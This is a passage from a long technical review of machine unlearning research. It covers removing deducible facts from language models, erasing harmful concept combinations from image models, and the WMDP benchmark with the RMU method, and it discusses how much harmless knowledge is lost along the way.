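- *Negative preference optimization* (NPO) does the same while limiting how far the model drifts from the original.
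- *Task vectors* come from training a copy too hard on the target and then subtracting the resulting change in the weights from the original model.
- *Who's Harry Potter*, named after its first use, also starts from an overtrained copy, but lowers the probability of the words that the copy favours.

Each method has a setting that can be adjusted to increase forgetting, but this also increases damage. No setting of any method, on any of the models, reached an average of 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest, with a recall of 0.75 when accuracy was kept to at least 0.8, and an accuracy of 0.77 when recall was kept to at least 0.8. Who's Harry Potter did far worse, with accuracies between 0.07 and 0.21 when recall was at least 0.8.

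The 0.77 was a near miss, but the threshold was lenient, since a recall of 0.8 still leaves the target fact deducible. The average also hides how uneven the damage was. When gradient ascent reached that recall in removing a single fact from the two Llama models, more than 80% of the biographical facts survived but only about 60% of the family relationships did.

The scores are approximate because finding the minimal set that best matches a method's deletions can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm stays fast as the problem grows. Wu and colleagues instead generated minimal sets at random. Their program picks one fact to delete from every deduction of the target, does the same for every deduction of the facts it picked, and then restores any fact that didn't need to be deleted. For more than half of the facts, it found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets. If it missed the best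 match, the true recall would be somewhat higher than reported.

In this experiment, gradient ascent could remove the target on its own without much damage. But the methods were trained only on the target, without being given the other facts that supported it, so those facts disappeared only as a side effect. The result shows that forgetting a fact doesn't neatly extend to the facts it can be deduced from. It doesn't show that a method would fail if it were given the right list of facts to delete.

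### Are well-connected facts harder to remove?

One might expect facts with many connections to resist unlearning, and unlearning to work best on isolated facts, such as a private person's telephone number, which nothing else implies. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested whether well-connected facts resist unlearning, using questions about the Harry Potter novels and about US senators. They built a network linking people and things that appear together in the source text, and scored each question by how close the names in it lie to the centre of the network.

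Before unlearning, the four models in the study recalled well-connected facts more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After the Who's Harry Potter method, the correlation was weaker but still positive (0.16 to 0.33). After gradient ascent combined with a penalty for changing other outputs, it became negative (−0.14 to −0.25) for every model on both subjects, meaning that the models now tended to recall better-connected facts less often.

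Shah and colleagues suggest that related facts share parameters, so each step of gradient ascent against one also damages the others. This would fit the family experiment, where unlearning damaged facts about relationships more than facts about birthplaces. The correlations are modest (−0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation), and they concern recalling facts rather than deducing them. Still, "hard to remove" seems to be the wrong description of a well-connected fact, because some methods remove it fairly easily, along with related facts.

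### Facts that are only probably true

Real knowledge rarely follows strict rules. Wei and colleagues consider a model that has to forget who runs a certain company. Even if nothing it still knows strictly implies the answer, it may know that a particular person oversees operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions. A list of fixed rules could miss all of these clues.

They therefore built a test that allows for uncertainty. For each model, it uses 200 real facts from the encyclopaedic database YAGO3-10. For each fact, they asked the unlearned model about related facts up to three hops away and kept those it affirmed with enough confidence. A stronger language model then read the list and, without drawing on its own knowledge, rated from 0 to 5 how confidently it could infer the deleted fact. On a sample of 50 deleted facts, its ratings correlated strongly with those of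 three PhD students.

Counting the supporting facts lowered the effectiveness score for unlearning by at least 20% for most combinations of method and model, and by over 30% for more than half. In one case, a model's answer on whether B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto had become uncertain. But the model still retained the claims that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place, and the judge inferred the original fact from these.

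That inference is only a good guess, since an architect doesn't design every building a client owns. Counting guesses makes the test stricter than the one on the invented family. The stricter test is probably right for hazards, because a person who can check a guess doesn't need a proof. It also means a developer has to delete more, because facts that only suggest the answer now count as support.

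The results also show how far forgetting conflicts with usefulness. When at least 80% of a model's answers on nearby, unrelated facts stayed the same, most of the supporting facts usually survived too, and so did the ways of deducing the target fact. Some of the runs that forgot most thoroughly also badly damaged nearby knowledge. One run on Llama 3 8B scored 0.904 for forgetting but left only 17.5% of the model's answers on nearby facts unchanged. A few runs balanced the two better. A lightweight version of NPO scored 0.585 on Llama with 93.6% of nearby answers unchanged, but the same method scored 0.004 on Qwen, which is almost no forgetting.

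### Choosing which facts to give up

If forgetting doesn't spread to the right supporting facts on its own, a developer can try to choose which ones to remove. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) treat this choice as a *minimum cut*, a standard problem about networks. Each person or thing is a point, and each fact is a line between two points. In the first family, one path runs from Camila to Xavier to Wyatt and another from Camila to Nora to Wyatt. A cut is a set of lines whose removal leaves no path from Camila to Wyatt.

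Every line has a weight, and the program looks for the cut with the lowest total weight. Wang and colleagues set the weight for deleting a fact equal to the model's confidence in it. In an invented example, the model's confidence is 0.9 in the father fact, 0.7 in the husband fact, 0.95 in the mother fact and 0.8 in the sister fact. The program would delete the husband and sister facts, for a total of 1.5. The other three possible cuts have totals between 1.65 and 1.85.

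Standard algorithms find minimum cuts quickly, which avoids the NP-hard search. But confidence is a rough proxy for usefulness, since a model may assign high confidence to trivia and low confidence to something people need. If it assigns nearly full confidence to all the supporting facts, as it might well do with textbook material, the weights are almost equal and the program just deletes as few facts as possible.

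Wang and colleagues build the network by asking the model for facts about the target's subject, then for facts about everything it mentions, until they reach the target's object. They supplement its answers with names decoded from its internal layers, which on one model raised the share of targets with at least one usable path from 76% to 93%. Another language model removes paths that don't support the target. Wang and colleagues then add the facts in the cut to the forget set, alongside the target, and apply an ordinary unlearning method to the whole set.

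They tested this on the seven Harry Potter novels. For example, a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny are siblings may still know that Arthur is the father of both. They chose the 100 targets with the most supporting paths. The forgetting score for each path is 1 if the model now gets any of the path's facts wrong or answers "Unknown". Otherwise it is the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the weakest fact. Local knowledge is the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer hasn't changed. The table gives the results for NPO with an added term for the retain set.

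| Model and facts deleted | Size of forget set | Forgetting score | Local knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Gemma 4 31B, targets and all supports found | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Gemma 4 31B, targets and minimum cut | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, targets only | 100 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, targets and all supports found | 616 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
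| Qwen3.5 27B, targets and minimum cut | 236 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

On Gemma, deleting every supporting fact gave nearly perfect forgetting but destroyed four fifths of the local knowledge. The minimum cut deleted about a quarter as many supporting facts and kept most of the local knowledge, but it achieved much less forgetting. It did considerably better on Qwen. One reason may be that a cut can't block paths the search hasn't found. On Gemma, the search found only about half as many usable paths as a reference network built from the novels contains (1,376 against 2,794), while on Qwen it found 2,618 against 3,197.

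A perfect forgetting score can mislead. When gradient ascent and plain NPO were used to delete all the supporting facts from Gemma, both scored 1.000 for forgetting, but local knowledge fell to zero and reasoning fell from 0.814 to zero. Both methods had accidentally destroyed the model's ability to make inferences, which no developer would choose, and it had forgotten the Weasleys only because it could no longer do much of anything. When gradient ascent was used to delete only the minimum cut, the reasoning score was 0.698.

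Some of the benefit comes from training on more examples. Wang and colleagues checked this on Qwen by enlarging the targets-only forget set to match the minimum cut's 236 examples. Unlearning the minimum cut still made the model forget more with all five methods, by between 0.033 and 0.167, but it always preserved less local knowledge. Comparing these runs with the original ones suggests that the extra examples account for between a third and three quarters of the improvement, and that choosing the right facts accounts for the rest.

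The method also weakens as the list of targets grows. With 50 targets on Qwen, the average forgetting score was 0.991. It fell to 0.915 with 100 and to 0.729 with 200, and one method's score dropped from 0.996 to 0.485. Wang and colleagues think the search may have covered the additional targets less well. This decline is worrying because removing 200 facts from a series of novels is a small job compared with removing any serious field of knowledge.

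Even the good scores are easy to overrate. The forgetting score is an average over paths, but a single intact path is enough to recover the target. A model with nine of its ten paths blocked could score 0.9 even though the fact can still be worked out through the tenth. The local knowledge score leaves out the supporting facts, as does Wei and colleagues' measure of nearby knowledge. The 0.844 on Gemma therefore measures how well the surrounding knowledge survived, but not how many of the supporting facts did, some of which the method was designed to delete.

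Deep unlearning breaks a dangerous combination by removing the model's knowledge of at least one part on every route to it, so anyone who needed that part for a harmless purpose loses it too. This loss is the main drawback of removing a dangerous combination, though it hardly matters for a fact about two fictional siblings. The best a developer can do is choose the parts that people will miss least.

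### When nobody can list the facts and rules

Families and novels suit this approach unusually well because the people and relationships have names, and 48 rules are enough to connect them. A developer can in principle write down everything that matters and check whether the target fact can still be deduced.

The lists become unreliable even slightly outside these settings. The rules in the family experiment all cover cases where certain facts together imply another fact, and none covers reasoning by elimination, as when a detective rules out every suspect but one. That omission could matter, because on one model in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, NPO removed 28.4% of the accuracy on direct questions but only 4.7% on questions that required elimination. The minimum cut has a similar limitation because it looks for chains that run from one name to another. The clues about the head of the company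 are instead separate pieces of weak evidence about the same person, which make a strong case because there are many of them.

Practical know-how fits this approach even less well. Most of it, like the ability to cook from a French cookbook, can't be written as triples, and there is often another way to get the same result. Wu and colleagues call for a framework that can handle more complex facts and deductions, and Dahal and colleagues say their benchmark leaves out complex reasoning and reasoning across fields.

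Without a list of facts and rules, a developer can't compute the smallest set of deletions that would stop a model from working out a fact again, or tell whether a given set is enough. Deleting more to be safe is likely to damage many harmless skills, because the knowledge that supports a practical skill tends to be general and supports them too.

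## Can an image model forget a combination and keep its parts?

Nobody has clearly shown that a language model can lose one inference and keep the facts behind it, but researchers have tried something similar with image models. A child and a glass of wine are each harmless in a picture, but a picture of the child drinking the wine shows underage drinking. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* to define a task they call *concept combination erasing*.

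The paper defines a concept as any object, attribute or style that the model can draw, and a combination as several concepts joined by "and". Combinations that depict the same thing, such as "kids drink wine" and "boys drink beer", share a *theme*. The task is to change the weights so that the model becomes much less likely to draw the theme but stays nearly as good at drawing everything else, including children and wine separately.

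The task covers whole themes because blocking one wording leaves the others available. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) measured a similar problem with single concepts. They used six methods to erase broad categories from an image model, then prompted it for members of each category. In nine of the 11 categories, at least 75% of the pictures still showed the erased category, whichever method they used. For example, a model could still draw a bicycle after "vehicle" was erased.

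### How the model draws, and how the erasing works

Nie and colleagues worked with Stable Diffusion v1.5, a *diffusion model* released in 2022. Such a model is trained on captioned pictures with random noise added, and it learns to predict the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly predicts the noise and removes a little of it. In the early steps the picture is almost all noise, so the model can only determine the broad content, such as where a figure stands and what it holds. Later steps add details but hardly change the layout. Whether a child and a glass of wine appear together therefore depends mostly on the early steps.

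The method, called COGFD, begins by listing combinations that share a theme. One copy of GPT-4 takes a starting phrase, such as "kids drink wine", and writes phrases with the same meaning ("children consume wine"), phrases that fall under it ("minor imbibes wine") and its parts (kid, drink, wine). A second copy checks the list, and new phrases become starting points for further rounds. This produces a graph linking combinations to each other and to their parts.

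In one case, the first copy listed "youth drinks beverage", and the second corrected it to "youth drinks alcoholic beverages". Without the correction, the training would have targeted pictures of teenagers drinking orange juice. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that this approach depends heavily on the language model's reasoning and may inherit its biases.

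COGFD then trains the image model on the phrases in the graph while keeping a frozen copy of the original for comparison. For any phrase, let *D* be the difference between the noise that the two models predict, added up over the early steps. Training makes this quantity small:

*α* × exp(−*D*(combination)) + (1 − *α*) × exp(*D*(part 1) + … + *D*(part *k*))

The first term shrinks as the model's output for the combination moves away from the original, and the second grows as its output for any of the parts does. Nie and colleagues set *α* to 0.1, which strongly favours keeping the parts. Before training, every *D* is zero and the total is 1. Completely forgetting the combination can lower the total by only 0.1, and a combined *D* of about 0.11 on the parts is enough to cancel that. Unlike in the simple unlearning objective for language models, the reward for forgetting is limited, while the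 penalty for damaging the parts keeps rising.

### What happened to the combinations and the parts

Nie and colleagues erased pairs of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in sketch style. They measured forgetting with CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a picture matches a text. The average score for the erased pairs fell from 33.1 to 22.4, while the score for their parts fell only from 31.4 to 29.8.

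The early steps mattered most. Training on only the first quarter of the drawing process lowered the pairs' score to 22.4, while training on only the last quarter left it at 31.0. Even training on only the first hundredth lowered it to 23.1.

When Nie and colleagues removed the links between combinations and their parts from the graph, the score for the parts dropped to 25.0. The parts seem to survive because the training lists and protects them, not because a combination separates from them naturally.

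CLIP scores are hard to interpret because no particular score marks the point where a picture stops showing something. A second test is easier to interpret. Nie and colleagues trained a model to forget each of 100 pairs made from ten objects and ten styles. They then asked for pictures of other pairs that shared the object or the style, and used a program trained on this kind of picture to check whether the shared part appeared. The table compares COGFD with five methods designed to erase single concepts.

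| Method | Shared object recognised | Shared style recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| COGFD | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| SALUN | 91.6% | 42.8% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| CA | 80.9% | 71.8% |
| FMN | 69.4% | 89.7% |
| ESD | 47.5% | 41.1% |

SALUN removed the pair largely by destroying the style, while FMN did more damage to the object. All six methods passed the test on the erased pair, so only the tests on other pairs revealed this damage. Many studies of language models lack tests on other pairs as a control.

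But the model may just have stopped responding properly to requests that mention both the object and the style, so the experiment doesn't quite show that it learned to keep them apart. Nie and colleagues continued training until the program recognised neither the cat nor the sketch style in the model's images of a sketched cat. A model that had only stopped joining the two might have produced a cat in some other style.

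A separate test covered ten harmful themes, including underage drinking, drunk driving and weapons in schools, with 100 phrases for each. For each theme, each method erased one phrase. The model then generated five pictures for each of the other 99 phrases, and people judged whether the 495 pictures showed the theme. On all ten themes, COGFD reduced the harmful pictures much more than the five baselines did.

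This comparison favours COGFD, because the baselines trained on a single phrase and had no graph to suggest related ones. Nie and colleagues also wrote the test phrases with the help of GPT-4, the model that built the graph, so some may closely resemble the training phrases. The test didn't measure how well the parts survived. The best evidence that they survive comes from tests on cats and painting styles, while the best evidence that a whole theme disappears comes from tests on themes such as underage drinking. Apart from a few worked examples, no test measured both on the same material.

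### A harder test on a newer model

In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested COGFD on different combinations and a newer model. They collected 51 pairs of harmless concepts that become harmful in the same picture, such as a syringe and white powder, which together suggest drug use. On Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to v1.5, they then tried nine ways of suppressing the ten pairs that had the most test prompts.

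The results were much weaker. COGFD reduced the share of prompts that produced the harmful picture from 77% to 62%. The two concepts it was meant to keep out of the same picture still appeared together in 70% of the pictures, down from 81%. With KSCU, the method that did best, 55% of the prompts still produced the harmful picture.

COGFD kept the parts. The model drew single concepts correctly 95.4% of the time, compared with 95.9% before, and its score on harmless pairs hardly changed (89.8% to 89.6%). But its score for drawing concepts from the other harmful pairs fell from 88.5% to 74.5%, even though those prompts contained neither of the erased concepts. Zhang and colleagues count this as damage. A developer might be pleased to lose some of those pictures, but the drop means the change spread beyond its target.

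The switch of model may explain part of the disappointing result. Zhang and colleagues used default settings, and they point out that most of the methods were originally tuned for Stable Diffusion v1.4. COGFD might do better if someone adjusted it for the larger model. Still, a method that removes a harmful combination only on the model its inventors chose isn't much use to people working with other models.

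Another possible explanation is that Nie and colleagues had an easy job, because they were removing an ability that was already weak in their model. Older image models are bad at putting two requested things in one picture. Across all 51 pairs, the unmodified v1.5 did so only 48% of the time, compared with 77% for Stable Diffusion XL and 99% for FLUX.1, a more recent model. FLUX.1 avoided the harmful picture for only 1.6% of the prompts. Language models have also become better at joining facts, so success on an old one would be suspect for the same reason.

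Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that FLUX.1 represents the harmful combination separately from its parts. Its attention, the mechanism that links words to regions of the picture, mostly followed the individual concepts. When they compared finished pictures using CLIP, the harmful ones lay near or between pictures of the parts and formed no clear group. This evidence is only suggestive, because an attention map shows a small part of what a model computes. But if the model stores nothing extra for "syringe with white powder", there may be no separate piece of knowledge to delete, and training has to teach it an exception instead.

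A developer could leave the model alone and check its finished pictures, but this also works less well on unfamiliar combinations. Stable Diffusion's own safety filter caught none of the harmful pictures that Zhang and colleagues made with FLUX.1. Another detector, which they trained on some of their pairs, caught 91% of harmful pictures when tested on the same pairs, but only 68% when tested on new ones.

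### What else disappears

Most research on erasing concepts from image models concerns single concepts, such as nudity or an artist's style. It is useful here because the erased concept nearly always appears in pictures alongside harmless ones, and erasing it can erase those too.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, studied whether erasing a concept from an image model also damages harmless concepts that often appear with it. For example, a model that has forgotten nudity should still be able to draw a person. They asked for pictures of a person and counted how often CLIP matched the result to "person" rather than to any of 80 unrelated objects. The original model scored 0.97. After a method called STEREO erased nudity, the model scored 0.11, partly because the people it drew had become barely recognisable. When another method,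 MACE, removed Van Gogh's style, the score for stars fell from 0.89 to 0.05.

These scores depend on the program that judges the pictures. A method called AdvUnlearn scored only 0.36 for "person" with CLIP, but when Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with a similar program, AdvUnlearn got the highest score of any model, including the original. Human raters still confirmed the general pattern, and the CLIP scores agreed closely with the raters' counts.

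Kim and colleagues then built a method that collects words for things that appear alongside the target, discards those too close to it, and trains the model to keep the rest. It removed nudity from ordinary test pictures and scored 0.94 for "person". As with COGFD, the harmless concepts survived when the training explicitly protected them, which is encouraging but requires someone to know which concepts need protecting.

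Erasing a concept can also damage a model's general ability to combine things. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) removed nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 16 methods, then asked for harmless pictures, such as a green banana and a brown dog. Scores for colours fell by an average of 29%, and scores for placing objects correctly relative to each other fell by 41%.

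Averages exaggerate the typical damage, because a few methods nearly destroyed the model. Komaei Koma and colleagues put 12 of the methods through a second test, and three of them did very badly at everything. For the other nine, the average score for drawing single objects stayed at 0.925. Their average score for drawing two objects in one picture fell from 0.351 to 0.268, a loss of about a quarter that a test of single objects alone would have missed.

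This pattern is a particular problem for dangerous combinations, because a method could appear to remove one by making the model worse at combinations in general. COGFD probably didn't do this on Stable Diffusion v1.5, because the objects and styles mostly still appeared in other pairs. The damage isn't inevitable, either. A method called ACE removed nudity for 99.5% of the test prompts and left the two-object score at 0.343, though it did worse at placing objects correctly.

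Saha and colleagues found that erasing a combination also damages neighbouring ones. After they erased "blue couch", the model could no longer draw a blue chair. Across their whole test, edited models drew the things they were supposed to keep 53–67% of the time, down from 92% before editing. Attributes also moved to the wrong object. When they erased "couch" and asked for a blue couch and a potted plant, they got two blue plants. The colour, size or material meant for the erased object appeared on the other one in 52–61% of pictures, up from 35%.

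### Does overlap make some damage unavoidable?

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that these failures have a common cause. Inside an image model, related concepts such as horse and donkey produce similar patterns of activity. If a developer changes the patterns for one, the other changes as well. Under some assumptions about how smoothly pictures depend on this activity, they prove that

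*γ* ≥ *κ*(1 − *ε*) / *L*

Here *κ* is the share of the target's patterns that overlaps with other concepts, from 0 to 1, and *ε* is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the target. *γ* is the average change in activity on prompts for other concepts, and *L* describes how strongly such changes can affect what appears in the picture. If there is any overlap, erasing the target completely must also disturb other concepts.

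The experiments fit this. None of the 13 methods tested both erased a concept thoroughly and preserved its neighbours well. STEREO almost always removed the target, but its average score for neighbouring concepts was 18 out of 100. It did worst where the estimated overlap was largest, scoring less than 2 after erasing "dog" (overlap 0.89), compared with 32 after erasing "castle" (overlap 0.27). A gentler method, SEOT, scored 85 for neighbouring concepts, but the target reappeared for about a quarter of the prompts that described its usual surroundings without naming it, such as a jockey at a racetrack when the target is a horse.

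The experiments cover only single objects, but the definition of overlap is discouraging for combinations. Every picture of a child drinking wine is also a picture of a child, so the patterns for the combination lie entirely within the patterns for "child", and the overlap *κ* equals 1, the worst possible value.

The theorem doesn't prove that a combination can't be removed cleanly. The prompts for "child" include requests for a child drinking wine, and under the theorem any change in the model's output for those requests counts as damage, even though the developer wants that change. The theorem doesn't show whether the change also affects images of children drinking milk. Only experiments can show that, and their results so far conflict.

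### Nobody has tested how long the erasure lasts

Nie and colleagues say that changing the weights is safer than adding a filter, because users can get around a filter and because the developer can release the changed weights. That makes it especially important that the erasure is hard to undo, but they don't report trying to bring an erased combination back.

Attempts to remove single concepts give reason for concern. After MACE had removed nudity from a model, Kim and colleagues found none in its ordinary test pictures. When they deliberately tried to recover it, nudity appeared in 62% of pictures, slightly more than the 57% they got from the original model in the same way. With their own removal method, the figure was 11%.

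A proper test of COGFD would train the model further, first on unrelated pictures and then on a few pictures of the erased combination. It would also give the model a picture of one part and ask it to add the other, which many current image tools allow. Without such tests, we can't tell whether the model lost the combination or only stopped drawing it in response to certain phrases.

### What carries over to text

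Removing a combination achieves more in an image model than in a language model, mainly because a harmful picture has to show its parts together. Someone with separate pictures of a child and a glass of wine would still have to edit them together to get a picture of underage drinking, whereas someone who gets two facts in separate answers can combine them just by thinking.

COGFD would also be hard to transfer to language models. It concentrates training on the first quarter of the drawing process, when the broad content of the image takes shape. A language model can combine two facts at any point in a long answer or in the reasoning before it, so training has no obvious equivalent stage to concentrate on. Listing the different ways to describe the theme would be harder too, since anyone can suggest other descriptions of a child drinking wine, but it takes an expert to recognise all the ways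 of describing a technical hazard.

The problem is easier for text in one respect, because technical instructions usually have to be right to work. A method that only made the combination unreliable might therefore still prevent a good deal of harm. The image experiments can't measure how much, because a picture of underage drinking is harmful even if the child has six fingers and the wine is the wrong colour.

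## Can unlearning stop the harmful uses of a concept and keep the harmless ones?

Most researchers who want to remove real hazards from a language model have tried to remove a whole body of hazardous knowledge, then checked that the model still works for other things. They rarely target a combination. The best-known attempt dates from 2024, and researchers still use its questions and method for comparison.

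### Removing a hazardous subject

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of multiple-choice questions that measure how much hazardous knowledge a model has about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The conference version has 3,668 questions, each with four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%.

Publishing questions about actual weapons would be dangerous, so these questions cover knowledge that leads up to a hazard, is close to it or is one component of it. Experts removed any questions they considered too sensitive. They kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private check. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable proxy for the more sensitive ones, at least in biology.

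WMDP's questions about components matter most for dangerous combinations. Li and colleagues reason that if a hazard needs several components, removing knowledge of them makes the hazard less likely. They limited the loss of harmless knowledge by choosing components whose main use is offensive, but a developer can't do that when every component is ordinary textbook material. They also point out that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. WMDP doesn't measure that ability.

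Their unlearning method is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). As a model reads a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*, which the later layers use. RMU disturbs the activations on hazardous text and holds them steady on harmless text, by training the model to make this quantity small:

‖*h*(forget set) − *c* × *u*‖² + *α* × ‖*h*(retain set) − *h*₀(retain set)‖²

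*h* is the activations at one chosen layer, *h*₀ is what the original model produces at the same layer, and ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared differences, averaged over all the tokens. The direction *u* is random but stays fixed during training, and *c* sets how far the activations are pushed along it. The first term trains the model to replace its activations on hazardous text with a meaningless signal, often a very large one, that later layers can't process. The second term penalises any change on harmless text, and *α* sets how heavily. For the model Zephyr 7B, *α* was 1,200.

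An earlier version of RMU pushed the activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding. Li and colleagues later found that the method worked because of the size of the push, so they switched to a random direction. The formula does not distinguish the hazardous part of a passage from the rest. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU as "non selective" and instead concentrates the push on the features that matter most for the forget set.

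### What disappeared with it

Li and colleagues used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from three models. They didn't remove hazardous knowledge of chemistry because they weren't sure the benefits of doing so would outweigh the damage. To see what else the models lost, they tested them on MMLU, a general exam with 57 subjects. The table gives scores in per cent before and after unlearning.

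| | Zephyr 7B | Yi 34B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
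| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

The three models' overall MMLU scores barely changed, but two models fell to the level of guessing on introductory virology, and all three did much worse on ordinary computer security. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so large losses in a few have little effect on the average. If every subject counted equally, Zephyr's losses in virology and computer security would together lower its average by only 0.8 points.

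Researchers still report average scores across subjects. For example, *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowers a model's WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.10% to 26.47% without changing its weights, and reports an MMLU drop from 58.90% to 58.05%. Those MMLU averages don't show whether the model can still explain how a firewall works.

The choice of retain set explains some of the damage. Li and colleagues had collected harmless papers on general biology and harmless text on programming, which would have best protected the neighbouring knowledge. They used Wikipedia articles instead, because RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set. Training on similar material risked teaching the model what it had just unlearned. They acknowledge that with Wikipedia as the retain set, RMU can't precisely control which knowledge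 is kept.

RMU was also tested on harmless school subjects. Unlearning economics lowered a model's econometrics score only from 45.6% to 41.2%, but unlearning law lowered its jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 37.0%. Damage to a neighbouring subject seems to depend on how much it shares with the unlearned one, as it did with related concepts in image models.

RMU lowered biology scores on WMDP more than cybersecurity scores, mainly because the biology scores started higher. It removed between 82% and 89% of the score above guessing in biology, and between 79% and 84% in cybersecurity. Li and colleagues expected the two fields to differ more in how much harmless ability a model loses. They argue that most cybersecurity knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders, whereas a model could forget the history of biological weapons programmes without getting worse at general biology.

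Their own results don't support this argument very well. Measured the same way, Zephyr and Yi lost nearly all of their virology score and Mixtral lost 63%, while the losses in computer security were between 40% and 64%. The biology forget set consisted of research papers that covered much more than history, so these results don't refute the argument, but they suggest that it holds for a narrower part of biology than the one removed. They recommend giving the public the unlearned model and letting vetted researchers use the original.

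As often happens after unlearning, further training also brought back the cybersecurity knowledge that RMU had removed.

### Why separate sets can't answer the question

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop helping burglars. The forget set contains burglars' guides to picking locks, and the retain set contains articles about cricket. After unlearning, the model fails every question about burglary and correctly answers every question about cricket. These results don't show whether it lost only its knowledge of burglary or everything it knew about locks. The developer could find out by asking it questions a locksmith would ask, but neither set contains any.

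*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) explains why the forget set leaves this question open, by separating two goals that researchers often confuse. *Untraining* removes the influence of particular examples, such as one customer's records. After untraining on a few pictures of circles, a model may still recognise circles because it was trained on many others. *Unlearning*, in the paper's stricter sense, removes the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent, including instances outside the forget set.

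Removing a hazard requires unlearning in this stricter sense, since nobody can list every harmful text. But Triantafillou and colleagues note that a forget set that is only a sample doesn't uniquely specify the behaviour to remove. The burglars' guides, for instance, are examples of text about burglary, about lock-picking and about locks in general. The method has to generalise from them, and only examples of what the model should keep can establish how far.

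In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual benchmarks misrepresent how well unlearning works because their forget and retain sets are so different. They ask how a model that has unlearned biological weapons should answer when asked whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraine. Botox is a medicine made from a toxin that could also be used as a weapon, so the question belongs partly to both sets.

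Most of Hu and colleagues' tests are simpler than this. They draw on four existing benchmarks, and each prompt combines a question from the forget set with an unrelated question from the retain set. A model that has unlearned Harry Potter might have to answer one question about Harry and another about a different series of novels. It should fail the first and answer the second, but they found that the unlearned models gave much less of the retained information than when asked the harmless question alone.

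Another test replaced wrong answers in ordinary exam questions with terms that are common in the forget set. For example, an algebra question might offer three numbers and the name of a viral protein. The right answer is still there, and anyone who can do the algebra can rule out the new option. But some unlearned models started answering incorrectly or at random, apparently because they had learned to react to the vocabulary wherever it appeared.

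Existing methods did much worse on these tests than on the original benchmarks, and simple methods such as gradient ascent often matched or beat more recent ones. But the tests mostly measure whether forbidden material disrupts an unrelated task, for example when a question about Harry Potter appears next to one about another novel. Testing whether a model can still use a shared concept harmlessly requires harmful and harmless questions about the same concept.

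### Harmful and harmless uses in pairs

Kale and Harris (2026) built a benchmark of this kind in *ConceptGuard*. It contains 2,583 pairs of texts covering 68 dual-use concepts. Their definition of dual-use includes harm that depends on how a concept is combined with others. In each pair, one text uses the concept harmfully and the other harmlessly. For example, the harmful text for disinformation might be a fake news story, and the harmless one might explain how to spot one. Cybersecurity has the most pairs, with 302, followed by social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access) with 219 and disinformation with 103.

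The harmful texts came from an existing collection of GPT-3.5 answers. Kale and Harris used GPT-5 to identify the dual-use concept behind each request and to write a harmless counterpart of similar length and structure. Two annotators merged overlapping concepts, discarded doubtful cases and checked a sample of the harmless texts. The harmful texts form the forget set, and the harmless texts form the retain set.

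The experiment has two stages. The researchers first fine-tune a model on both halves, so that it learns the harmful and harmless texts together. They then use an unlearning method to remove the harmful half. They tried four methods:

- Gradient ascent, combined with ordinary training on the retain set.
- SimNPO, a simplified version of negative preference optimization that no longer compares the model with the original.
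- RMU.
- UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the probabilities of the words it should forget.

The four models were Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

To measure the results, they ask each model harmful and harmless questions based on the texts, and another language model, GPT-5.4, scores the answers from 0 to 1. It scores answers to harmless questions for helpfulness and answers to harmful questions for harmfulness. For each concept,

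contextual separation = average helpfulness − average harmfulness

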